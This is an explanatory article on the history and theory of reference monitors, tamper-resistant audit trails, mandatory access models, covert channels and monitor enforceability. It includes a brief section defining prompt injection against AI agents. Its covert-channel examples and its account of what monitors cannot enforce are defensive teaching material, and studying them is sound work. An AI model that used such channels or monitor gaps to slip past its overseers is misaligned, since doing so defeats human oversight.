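# Reference monitors and tamper-resistant audit trails, from secure operating systems to AI agents

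## Background: shared computers, the reference monitor and the audit trail

A reference monitor is an access-control design in which a single checkpoint compares every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file or a region of memory, with a list of what that program may do. An audit trail records these attempts and other security-related events so that someone can later establish who did what. Both ideas took shape in work for the US military in the 1970s and 1980s. The armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but found that no computer on the market could stop users from reading data above their clearance.

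### Why sharing a computer was a problem

Early computers mostly served one user at a time, so operators could protect classified work by isolating it. They could run a job behind a locked door, then clear the memory and put the tapes away before the next job started.

Time-sharing took the isolation away. A time-sharing system keeps several users' programs in main memory at once and switches the processor among them so fast that each user rarely notices the others. This made far better use of an expensive machine. But the separation between users now existed mainly in software. The operating system, which schedules the other programs and hands out memory and devices, had to keep a user with a Confidential clearance away from Top Secret data in the same memory. (A clearance is permission, which a government grants after an investigation, to see information up to a given level of classification.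 The US levels run from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret.)

The Defense Department set up a task force on the problem in October 1967, under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, ranked systems by how much a user could make the machine do. The lowest-ranked systems only answered set queries, while the highest-ranked let users write any program they liked, including new compilers. The higher a system ranked, the harder it was to protect. Ware also observed that operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every condition. The task force thought it unwise, for the time being, to let one machine serve both cleared users and uncleared users on unprotected lines. The government kept the report classified until 1975, so few people outside the defense world read it.

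### The malicious user

James P. Anderson, a consultant who had sat on Ware's technical panel, led a second study for the US Air Force in 1972. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) wrote that the first study might even have done harm, because the criteria it gave were necessary but not sufficient to make a system secure.

Anderson began by describing the threat more precisely. The existing defenses were locked rooms, guards and encrypted lines, which worked against outsiders who first had to get in. Anderson's "malicious user" already has a legitimate account, perhaps a low clearance, and permission to write and run programs. This threat disappears by definition if everyone on the machine holds the highest clearance, which was the usual arrangement at the time. That arrangement was expensive, since the Air Force had to clear every user to the top level or buy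 separate machines. Anderson thought that a way to share machines safely might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

The study's second volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), explains how such a user would attack. Most processors of the day ran in one of two states. The hardware confined a program to its own stretch of memory in the ordinary state, but not in the supervisor state, which the operating system used. A user's program had to call the operating system for basic services such as reading a disk, and the operating system carried them out with no limit on what it could access. Often the routine that did the work had no way to identify its caller. So the attacker searched the operating system's more than 100,000 instructions for a routine that mishandled a nonsensical parameter or an unexpected interruption.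 A single such routine could let the attacker fetch other people's files, read the password list or replace part of the operating system.

People had tried to secure systems by finding and fixing their flaws. "Tiger teams", groups that broke into systems to test them, had succeeded every time that Anderson knew of. He pointed out that even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure. Walker made the same point in 1980 in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, arguing that there will always be one more flaw that nobody has found. HP's security manual for its OpenVMS operating system gives this as the reason researchers gave up on correcting flaws one by one and looked for a model of how a secure system should be built. They settled on the reference monitor.

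### One request, from program to record

The model divides a system into subjects and objects. A subject is an active party that requests access, such as a user or a process (a running program) that acts for a user. An object is anything protected that a subject may use, such as a file, a memory segment or a device. The same program can be a subject when it reads a file and an object when another program tries to run it. Anderson pictured the permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as read, write or execute.

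Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance runs a report-writing program, and the program requests read access to a file called X.

1. At login, the system has checked the analyst's password and attached the analyst's identity and clearance to the processes that the analyst starts. The process that runs the report program is the subject. X is the object.
2. The program cannot reach the disk by itself. It issues a system call, a request to the operating system, and the hardware passes control to the protected code that handles such calls.
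3. That code looks up the subject, the object and the kind of access. The analyst needs permission to read X, and in a system that enforces military rules the classification of X must also be no higher than Secret.
4. If both conditions hold, the system opens the file for the program. If either fails, the program gets an error and nothing else.
5. In both cases the system can write a record with the date and time, the user, the type of event, its success or failure, and the name of the file. Where files carry classification labels, the record includes the label too.

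The fields in step 5 come from the Department of Defense's evaluation standard (1985), which lists opening a file among the events a system must be able to record. Walker follows a longer request, in which a user on one computer reaches a file on another across a network. The check still works because the checking code runs directly on the hardware and handles every interrupt, so no request can reach an object without passing the check.

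Several terms describe what surrounds step 3, each wider than the one before.

- The **reference monitor** is the abstract design: every access by a subject to an object gets checked against what that subject may do. It contains no code.
- The **reference validation mechanism** is the actual hardware and software that carry out the check. Here it is the code that does the lookup, together with the circuits that stop the report program from going around it.
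- The **security kernel** is the small part of the operating system that contains the reference validation mechanism and the functions it depends on, such as the code that maintains the list of permissions.
- The **trusted computing base**, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. It takes in the kernel, the processor, the login program that established who the analyst was, and the software that writes the record.

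The report program is outside all of these. It may be full of bugs, or a hostile stranger may have written it, and it still cannot open a file that the analyst has no right to open. (It can misuse the files that the analyst does have a right to, which is a separate problem and a hard one.)

The original documents use these terms less consistently. The Department of Defense quotes Anderson as calling the security kernel the "combination of hardware and software which implements the reference monitor concept", but in Anderson's text those words define the reference validation mechanism. His kernel is only software in the first volume, and in the second it also includes the code that admits users and stores their permissions. The department preferred the broader term TCB because it wanted to grade commercial systems that had no separate kernel. In some of those, the TCB was the whole operating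 system.

### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson required that the reference validation mechanism be tamper-proof, always be invoked, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The mechanism's decisions cannot be relied on if a program can alter the mechanism or its list of permissions, a point Anderson thought too obvious to argue.

The second requirement is now usually called complete mediation. Anderson argues that if designers exempt some programs from the check, perhaps because the programs are old and reliable or slow to check, those programs become part of the security apparatus. Nothing restrains them, so security depends on their being correct, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze. Each exemption therefore adds to the code that somebody has to verify.

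Without the third requirement, nobody can know whether the other two hold. A mechanism too big to examine might be tamper-proof and always invoked, but no one would have grounds for certifying it. Anderson puts the requirement more strongly in the second volume, where being small enough amounts to being capable of proof. Eight years later, Walker's version of the list leaves out size and requires the kernel to be complete, isolated and correct, where correct means that it does what its designers intended and nothing more. This version seems better, since small size was only a means to correctness.

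Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that kept each user's program inside its own memory, which looks like a reference validation mechanism. But most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, even while it was working for a user, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. It was also open to tampering, since several teams had already broken in. Anderson held that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the time. He expected a remedy to need suitable hardware, with access rights attached to each program and block of data, as well as new software.

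He also made clear that a reference monitor assumes the system has identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody can tamper with the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

### Keeping the record and reading it

None of the three requirements mentions keeping a record, but HP's account of the model includes the audit trail as one of its five parts, alongside the subjects, the objects, the authorization database and the monitor itself. Before the reference monitor was proposed, Ware had already wanted the system to log all relevant dealings between users and the machine, including the security officer's own.

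A monitor needs an audit trail because it checks only whether each access is authorized. A clerk with permission to read every personnel file can read them all in one night without breaking any rule the monitor enforces. In a 1980 report, whose introduction appears in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, Anderson called the audit trail virtually the only means of detecting actions that are authorized but excessive. The trail also depends on the monitor, because it covers only accesses that pass the point where the system writes it. Anderson noted that programmers could often get at database files directly, bypassing the application that was supposed to control and log access, and leave no trace in its logs.

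People often use "audit" for both logging, which is recording the trail, and auditing, which is examining it. An organization can log a great deal and do almost no auditing, and Anderson's customer in 1980 came close to this. It had years of raw records on tape, but most of the audit reports went to its own data-processing staff, who included the people best placed to bypass the controls. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) recommends reviewing the trail at least once a week, and adds that waiting a week may be too long.

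A tamper-resistant trail is built so that unauthorized alteration is impossible or hard, for instance by using a storage device that can add records but cannot rewrite them. A tamper-evident trail may be easy to alter, but checking it reveals the alteration. Anderson's "tamper-proof" belongs with the first kind, and he uses "tamper resistant" for the same property elsewhere in the same volume. The difference matters more for a trail than for a monitor, because late detection is still useful for a trail. An auditor benefits from learning that someone changed the records days ago, but by the time an administrator learns that someone disabled the monitor, an intruder may already have taken the files.

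Modern tamper-evident trails rely on cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and the same data always gives the same hash. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so anyone who holds a trustworthy copy of the old hash can detect a change to the data by computing the hash again and comparing the two. Hash chains extend this method to detect changes in the order of records as well.

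### The Orange Book's classes

Anderson's requirements describe an ideal, and buyers needed a way to tell how close a product came to it. The Department of Defense's computer security center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, in August 1983, and the department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The Orange Book sorts systems into four divisions, from D (systems that failed to qualify for anything higher) up to A, and splits C and B into classes. Each class includes the requirements of the one below it. The lowest passing class, C1, has no audit requirement, and the first one appears at C2.

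| Class | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability, through login, an audit trail and isolation of resources |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels on data, and mandatory rules that compare them with users' clearances |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the policy, controls over all subjects and objects, and analysis of covert channels (ways of passing information through side effects) |
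| B3 | Security domains | A TCB that mediates every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyze and test |
| A1 | Verified design | No new functions beyond B3, but formal specification and verification of the design |

Anderson's three requirements apply in full only from B3 upward. A C2 system has an audit trail, but nobody has shown that every access goes through the checkpoint. The National Computer Security Center therefore concluded that in the lower classes, the trail may be the main tool for detecting a break-in but is also easiest for an intruder to corrupt.

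A vendor could not easily earn a higher Orange Book rating by adding features. The Department of Defense reasoned that when designers add security to a finished system, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes most of the system, and evaluators can do little except test it. Because no test of something so complex is exhaustive, such systems belong in the lower classes however many controls they have. NIST, the US standards agency, now lists the Orange Book as outdated and keeps it only for historical purposes.

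### Terms for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The model only produces text. The agent harness is the ordinary software that runs the model, gives it its inputs and carries out the calls. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. An agent following injected instructions is much like Anderson's malicious user, since it already has legitimate access and can often write and run programs. The agent doesn't have to intend harm to fit the term, which Anderson liked partly because it avoided arguments about motive.

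## Stating the rules the monitor must enforce

A reference monitor can work as designed and still enforce the wrong rules. Anderson's panel therefore wanted a formal statement of the rules before anyone designed a kernel. As Anderson noted, the reference validation mechanism only contains programs while they run, and doesn't define what a secure system is. Without that definition, no one can prove that the mechanism is correct.

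The panel called a statement of these rules a model. It had to cover how people would use the system, who might attack it, what permissions existed and what users could share. The Air Force's model had to account for users with different clearances, some of them malicious, who wrote their own programs, and for data ranging from Unclassified to Top Secret. Other uses and threats would call for a different model. Designers would derive the kernel from the model and check each stage of the implementation against it. The panel budgeted $300,000 for the modeling and $7 million for a prototype.

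### The access matrix

Anderson traced the reference monitor to earlier work by Butler Lampson and by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning, who had described permissions as a matrix of subjects and objects. Users of a real system keep creating and sharing files, so the model also needs rules for changing the matrix.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) restates a simple version of Lampson's rules. It represents the matrix as a set A of triples (p, o, r), each meaning that subject p holds right r to object o. Subject p may perform an operation that needs right r to o only if (p, o, r) is in A. Whoever creates an object gets a right to it called control, and only a subject with control of an object can delete it or change other subjects' rights to it. Subjects are also objects, so the same rules apply to creating and deleting them.

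These rules are called discretionary because owners set them at their own discretion, which makes them weak against Anderson's malicious user. Suppose the attacker writes a useful report program with a hidden function (a Trojan horse), and an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs it. The program has the analyst's rights, so it can read a Top Secret file and copy the contents into a file that the attacker may read. The matrix authorizes every step. Stopping the Trojan horse requires mandatory rules, which depend on labels that ordinary users and their programs cannot change.

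### Labels for secrecy and integrity

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known mandatory rules in the 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Their model gives each subject and object an access class, made up of a level and a set of categories. Levels, such as Secret and Top Secret, are ranked, while categories, such as ATOMIC and NATO, mark subject matter and have no order.

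One class dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Two rules use this test. A request must pass them as well as the access matrix.

- **Simple security property:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's class dominates the object's.
- **Star property:** a subject may write to an object only if the object's class dominates the subject's.

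For example, an analyst might be logged in at Top Secret with the NATO category and have every right to four files under the access matrix.

| File | Access class | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply plan | Secret, {NATO} | Allowed | Refused |
| Reactor report | Secret, {ATOMIC} | Refused | Refused |
| Joint plan | Top Secret, {ATOMIC, NATO} | Refused | Allowed |
| Analyst's notes | Top Secret, {NATO} | Allowed | Allowed |

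The monitor lets the analyst read the supply plan because Top Secret is at least as high as Secret and the analyst's categories include the file's only category. It refuses a write to the same file because the file's level is lower than the analyst's, so the file's class doesn't dominate the analyst's. The Trojan horse running for the analyst therefore can't copy Top Secret text into a Secret file. The analyst can't read the reactor report, even though it is only Secret, because the analyst lacks the ATOMIC category.

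The joint plan is the odd case because the analyst may write to it but not read it. "Write" here means adding to a file without seeing its contents. To both read and write a file, the analyst must have the same class as the file.

Because the secrecy rules allow blind writing, they don't stop a Secret user from filling a Top Secret file with nonsense. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, published integrity rules that reverse the secrecy rules. Biba's classes rank how far people can rely on a subject or object. A subject may read an object only if the object's integrity class dominates the subject's, and may write to it only if the subject's class dominates the object's. A high-integrity program that prints a company's checks therefore can't read a file that a low-integrity user wrote.

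A system that provides both kinds of protection needs separate labels for each. If one set of labels served both, subjects could read and write only within their own class.

### Programs that need exemptions

Some everyday functions don't fit these rules. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of a print spooler, the program that queues files for a printer. The spooler has to run at the highest class to read everyone's files. If the queued copies also had the highest class, users couldn't check on their own print jobs, so each copy keeps its owner's class. But then the spooler can't delete a copy after printing it, because deleting counts as writing and the star property forbids writing to a lower class. Designers usually made the spooler a trusted subject, which the kernel allows to break the rule.

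Anderson's point about exemptions applies to trusted subjects, so someone must verify them as well as the kernel. Bell and LaPadula included trusted subjects in the final version of their model, but Rushby reports that a survey by Carl Landwehr found they gave no technique for deciding when a process deserves the trust.

The ACCAT Guard, a worse case, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, while a human officer reviewed those going down. Its builders used a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so they had to write trusted processes solely to get around it. Verifying these processes took far more resources than planned. Rushby found it unclear what, if anything, the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security.

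Rushby faulted the idea that a central kernel should impose one policy on every part of a system. He proposed starting instead from an imaginary arrangement in which every user and service has a separate computer, with only a few communication lines between them. A file server controls who may read which file. A print server has only the powers that printing requires, such as asking the file server to delete a finished job. Designers then write specific rules for each server and verify them one server at a time.

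Separate machines cost money, so a separation kernel recreates this arrangement on a single processor. It keeps the components apart and provides the permitted channels between them, but contains no rules about classification. To verify that no other channels exist, Rushby suggested cutting the permitted ones. Two components communicate through a shared object, so the verifier replaces it with two objects, one for each component, and tries to prove that the components are isolated. If the proof succeeds, the shared object was the only channel. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England built a working separation kernel that took up only about 5,000 words of memory.

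Physical separation is also practical where there are enough machines. Rushby and Randell, in *A Distributed Secure System* (1983), designed a network of ordinary, untrusted UNIX computers, each assigned to a single access class. A small trusted unit between each computer and the network encrypts the computer's traffic with a key for its class, so computers in different classes can't read each other's messages. To share a file upward, a Secret user's computer sends a copy to a trusted file store. The store lets a Top Secret computer fetch the file but not change or delete it. The design also separates work in time by wiping a computer's memory before it changes class.

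Rushby and Randell point out a problem with letting Secret computers send files directly to Top Secret ones. The sender needs confirmation that the file has arrived, and that confirmation is itself a message from Top Secret to Secret.

Rushby expected skeptics to object that the print server and file server still depend on each other in complicated ways. He replied that the same dependencies exist in a system with a central kernel but are harder to see there. This seems right, because the print server's designers have to state the unusual powers it still needs, whereas a trusted subject gets a general license to ignore the star property.

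### Covert channels

Even a short confirmation can carry secret information, for instance if a Trojan horse on the Top Secret side varies its timing. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines the range of such paths. In its scenario, a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the data from reaching the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to other people's files isn't enough, because it could encode the data in the bill it sends or in whether a certain file is locked. It could also alternate between heavy and light disk use while another program measures the resulting changes in system speed.

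Lampson used the term covert channel only for effects like the last one, which nobody intended for communication. He classified leaks through stored information separately. The term now covers both. In a storage channel, one process changes something stored and another detects the change. In a timing channel, one process affects how long another's operations take.

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) measures a storage channel in Secure Xenix, a hardened variant of UNIX. The system tracks open files in a table of limited size. Suppose the table has one free entry left and a Top Secret program is trying to send bits to a Secret one.

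1. To send a 1, the Top Secret program opens a file and takes the last entry. To send a 0, it leaves the entry free.
2. The Secret program tries to open a file of its own. If the attempt fails because the table is full, it records a 1. If the attempt succeeds, it records a 0 and closes the file.
3. For the next bit, the Top Secret program keeps its file open, closes it or opens one, as needed.

On an IBM PS/2 computer, opening a file took 12 milliseconds and closing one took 0.2 milliseconds. The sender needed an average of 3.05 milliseconds per bit and the receiver 12.1, taken over the four possible cases (a 0 or a 1, following a 0 or a 1). Switching the processor from one program to the other and back added 6 milliseconds. The total was 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47.3 bits per second. A more exact method gives 47.63 bits per second.

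Neither program breaks the Bell–LaPadula rules on reading and writing files. Information leaks through the table, which the model doesn't treat as an object. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen recalls learning about this problem at MITRE, just after proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the model. The kernel's designer explained in a meeting that a high-level process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the model didn't cover the quota.

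How much a channel matters depends partly on its speed. The Orange Book suggested treating 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals ran at that rate. Millen was unimpressed by such thresholds, since the most valuable secret on a machine may be a 512-bit encryption key. The file-table channel could leak such a key in 11 seconds, and even a channel of one bit per second could do so in under nine minutes. Millen reports that Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, was asked at a workshop whether any malicious party had ever tried to use covert channels, and answered "Yes."

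Designers can close the file-table channel by giving each access class its own table, though this wastes space. They can also slow the channel by adding a delay when an attempt to open a file fails. The delay has little effect on honest users, because the table rarely fills up in normal use. Designers can also leave the channel open and audit its use, which a later section discusses.

### What a monitor can enforce

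It would be convenient if leaks like these just called for a better rule. Schneider proved that for a large class of monitors no rule will do. The monitors in question watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor sees only one execution, and only the part that has already happened, so a policy it enforces must meet three conditions:

- The policy judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
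- Once an execution has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some "bad thing" never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable executions and σ[..i] the first i steps of an execution σ. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, some prefix σ[..i] has no continuation in Γ.

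Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. Someone still has to list every operation that counts as sending, and some may be deep in the system.

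Access-matrix rules are safety properties too, but a ban on information flow is not. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the execution that actually happens. It can therefore only enforce a substitute rule, which blocks some harmless actions along with the leaks. The Bell–LaPadula rules are best understood as such a substitute, though an imperfect one, because information can still leak through covert channels.

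A monitor also can't guarantee that something good will happen. After a customer has paid, it can forbid the seller's program to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the program deliver, because the program can stop running.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by halting programs, because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory on this point by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

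*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own, as well as stop the program. Its example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. This policy is not a safety property, because a buyer who takes apples before paying can repair the violation by paying afterwards. If a monitor that can only stop programs allows the buyer to take the apples first, the buyer may never pay. If it stops the program, it may block an honest sale. The stronger monitor can hold the action back until it sees what the buyer does next. If the matching payment follows, the monitor releases both actions together. If the buyer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

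The gain depends on letting the monitor delay actions. Bauer and colleagues found that if programs can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass acceptable actions along without delay, even the stronger monitor enforces only safety properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) drops the requirement of immediate release. The monitor must still leave an acceptable execution unchanged, but it may release the actions late.

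Under this definition, they proved that the monitor can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, provided that it can check finite executions and that doing nothing is acceptable. Under such a property, an endless execution is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are acceptable. For example, an endless series of completed purchases is acceptable because the accounts balance after each one. The rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit is also an infinite renewal property. The monitor enforces it by holding back all the program's actions until the audit comes and then releasing everything.

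The method fails if the program may never reach an acceptable point. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. If it always opens a new file before closing the last one, it can obey this rule forever and still always have a file open. The monitor would then never be able to release the actions.

A more practical limit is that the monitor has to make a suppressed action look to the program as if it had worked. It can do this for a change to a local file, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't do this when the program sends an email and then waits for the reply. When an action depends on an outside system, as many of an AI agent's tool calls do, the monitor has to decide whether to allow it before the program's next action is known.

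## Routing every access through the monitor

Once designers settle the rules, they have to route every access through the code that enforces them. On the machines Anderson studied, most of the operating system ran without any such check because it ran in the unrestricted supervisor state.

Anderson blamed this on the hardware's limited memory protection. A typical processor had a bounds register that confined a program to one continuous block of memory. Suppose a program asks an operating system routine to sort a list. The routine needs both its own instructions and the caller's list, but they lie in separate blocks, and the register can't describe both. So the routine has to run in the supervisor state to reach the list, even though sorting needs no privileged instructions. In that state it can also reach everything else.

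Designers could have restricted such routines with software checks, but this would have made the system much slower. Anderson preferred hardware that used descriptors, which are small records that each give the location of a block of memory and the permitted kinds of access to it. If each user's process had its own table of descriptors, and operating system routines used the same table while working for that user, most of the operating system could reach only what the user could. The code that stored permissions and built the tables would still need verifying, but it was far smaller than a whole operating system. Descriptors alone don't make a machine secure. The Burroughs 6700 had them, but left some where user programs could reach them.

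### Hardware checks on every memory reference

One of the machines Anderson thought promising ran Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Laboratories. Schroeder and Saltzer (1972), in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, describe its second processor design. Memory consists of segments, each a separate array of words. A program never gives an absolute address. It gives a pair (s, w), meaning word w of segment s, and the processor handles every reference in the same way:

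1. It finds the process's descriptor table through a register that only the supervisor, the core of the operating system, can load.
2. It fetches descriptor number s from the table.
3. It compares the reference with the descriptor's flags for reading, writing and executing.
4. If the flags allow the reference, it computes the absolute address and goes ahead. Otherwise it traps, which means that it interrupts the program and passes control to the supervisor.

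The processor has to fetch the descriptor anyway to find the segment, so the check costs little.

The flags come from an access control list, which specifies who may use the segment and how. When a process first requests a segment, the supervisor finds the user's entry and builds a descriptor from it. Saltzer (1974) explains in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* that programs read and write all stored information by mapping it into memory as segments. Files therefore need no separate checking mechanism.

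Multics also divides each process into eight rings, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 7. Each descriptor gives the highest-numbered ring from which the process may write to the segment, and similar limits for reading and executing. A program in ring 4 can enter ring 0 only at designated entry points, called gates. The supervisor also runs under descriptors, except for the first hundred or so instructions after the machine starts.

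Rings prevent a program from using a more privileged service routine to access memory that the program can't access itself. Suppose a program in ring 4 calls a supervisor routine in ring 0 and passes it a pointer to an accounting table where the result should go. Only rings 0 and 1 may write to that table. The routine could write there on its own behalf, but the pointer carries the caller's ring number, and the hardware checks each reference using the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced the address. It therefore treats the write as coming from ring 4 and blocks it. The routine's programmer doesn't have to add a check of the caller's permissions, but the routine must still check that the values it receives make sense.

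All this required a new processor. The first Multics machine handled rings in software, and because programmers expected calls between rings to be slow, they put code in ring 0 that didn't need to be there. In 1973 ring 0, the most protected area, held about 300 of the system's 2,000 modules, and an error in any one of them could defeat the protection. Saltzer thought this was probably the most important weakness in the design.

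The hardware had two other limits. Input and output channels used absolute addresses, which bypassed the descriptors, so supervisor software had to control every transfer. The hardware also couldn't protect anything smaller than a segment. To let users see a database's averages but not its individual records, someone had to write a program in a lower-numbered ring that released only the averages.

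Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) moved access checks into a separate unit that also controlled access to devices. *A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements* (Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues, 1987) describes it as a minicomputer with a "security protection module" added. The module receives each address from the processor, follows one to three descriptors to find the data, and either completes the reference or traps. The system received an A1 rating in December 1984.

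SCOMP's devices can transfer data in two ways. In mapped transfers, the module checks every memory reference the device makes. In premapped transfers, it checks once, gives the device an absolute address and a range, and does not check the reads or writes that follow. Premapping is faster, but nothing stops a faulty device from accessing memory outside its range.

### A virtual machine monitor

Descriptors helped most in operating systems designed around them. A virtual machine monitor instead puts the check underneath an existing operating system. The monitor is a control program that gives each operating system what looks like its own computer, called a virtual machine. The operating system inside it, called the guest, runs without real privileges.

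Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out in the 1970s when this is possible. An instruction is privileged if it traps whenever a program executes it outside the processor's most privileged mode. An instruction is sensitive if it reads or changes the machine's privileged state, such as the current mode or the tables that control memory. A machine supports virtual machines if

sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions.

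Only the monitor runs in the most privileged mode. Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the hardware, but any sensitive instruction traps to the monitor, which emulates the effect it would have had if the guest were running on its own computer. If a sensitive instruction doesn't trap, the guest can read or change privileged state without going through the monitor.

Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers failed this test, as Hall and Robinson explain in *Virtualizing the VAX Architecture* (1991). Digital wanted a security kernel that could earn an A1 rating and still run its VMS operating system and ULTRIX, its version of UNIX. Karger, Zurko and colleagues, in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (1990), recount that Digital first considered a conventional kernel with a program on top to emulate VMS. The emulator would have cost about as much to develop as VMS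 itself, and programmers would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. The researchers instead built a virtual machine monitor, which reproduces the processor's instruction set, because an instruction set is simpler than an operating system and changes less often. The monitor remained a research system.

The VAX's four modes, from most to least privileged, were kernel, executive, supervisor and user. Several unprivileged operations depended on the mode or on the page tables, which record where each page of memory is and which modes may use it.

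| Operation | Problem in a virtual machine | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| MOVPSL, which reads the processor's status | Revealed the real mode without trapping | Returns the virtual machine's mode |
| CHM, which enters an equally or more privileged mode | Trapped to the mode requested, which might not be the monitor's | Traps to the monitor |
| REI, which returns to an equally or less privileged mode | Usually changed the mode without trapping | Traps to the monitor |
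| PROBE, which tests whether a caller may use a page | Used the real machine's mode and page permissions | Uses permissions translated by the monitor, and traps if they aren't ready |
| Any write to memory | Could mark a page as modified without telling the monitor | Traps on the first write, so that the monitor can mark the page |

Making the first four instructions privileged would have been simpler, but they are common, and standard VAX operating systems would no longer have run on the modified computer. Digital instead added a VM bit to the processor's status word to show whether a virtual machine was running. When a guest executes REI, for example, the following happens:

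1. The processor finds the VM bit set, clears it and traps to the monitor, passing along the decoded instruction.
2. The monitor works out the guest's new mode and records it in a special register that holds the virtual machine's status.
3. It switches to the correct stack for that mode, sets the VM bit again and resumes the guest.

When the bit is clear, REI works as it did before. Digital made these changes in microcode, the processor's internal program, and didn't need to alter the circuits.

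VMS used all four modes, but the monitor needed kernel mode for itself. The researchers therefore used ring compression, running both the guest's kernel and executive modes in the real executive mode. The altered instructions hid this from the guest. However, the memory hardware applied the same protection to both modes, so executive-mode code inside a virtual machine could read and write the guest kernel's pages. Karger and colleagues argued that this didn't weaken the security of VMS or ULTRIX. VMS already let executive-mode programs switch to kernel mode at will, and ULTRIX didn't use executive mode. Another operating system that relied on the boundary between the two modes would have lost some of its own protection, but the monitor would have remained safe.

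Ordinary memory references have to run without trapping, or the system would be unusably slow. The monitor controls them through a second set of page tables, called shadow tables. The guest writes its own page tables, but the hardware reads only the shadow tables. The monitor fills these in by replacing the guest's page numbers with real ones from the memory assigned to that guest.

Input and output needed a different solution because VAX programs normally control a device by reading and writing special memory locations, and the monitor would have had to simulate every such instruction. Digital changed the interface so that a guest first stores the details of a transfer and then writes to a single register called KCALL. That write traps to the monitor, which carries out the transfer. This replaced many traps with one, but both guest systems needed new device drivers, which took a few engineer-years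 to write.

In benchmarks that mixed text editing with transaction processing, VMS in a virtual machine ran at 47 to 48 percent of its speed on an unmodified VAX 8800. The checks are also coarse, because the monitor treats a virtual disk as a single object and does not distinguish the files inside it. A hostile program that takes over a guest can access everything that guest can reach, but nothing more. If several people share a virtual machine, the guest operating system has to keep track of who did what.

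### Checks that programmers place by hand

Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, runs on ordinary processors and checks accesses in its own code. At a developers' summit in 2001, the US National Security Agency presented a version of Linux with mandatory access control. According to *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002), Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, accepted the need for a general framework. But many groups had their own security projects, and he wanted them to supply their policies as loadable modules.

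The resulting framework, described in *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002), is a set of calls, known as hooks, placed where the kernel is about to use an internal object such as a file or process. Each hook passes the object and the requested operation to the security module, which allows the operation or returns an error. *The Loadable Security Module* (Wright, 2002) reports that most of the changes to the kernel were no bigger than this call and an error exit. The developers had also considered checking requests as they entered the kernel, but that was much slower and open to race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of two activities.

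A hook can examine the object that the kernel is about to use, which may differ from the one a program named earlier. But the hook runs only if the kernel's code calls it, so a Linux programmer who adds a new way to reach a file has to remember to include the call. In Multics, the hardware checks each memory reference whether or not the programmer thought about security.

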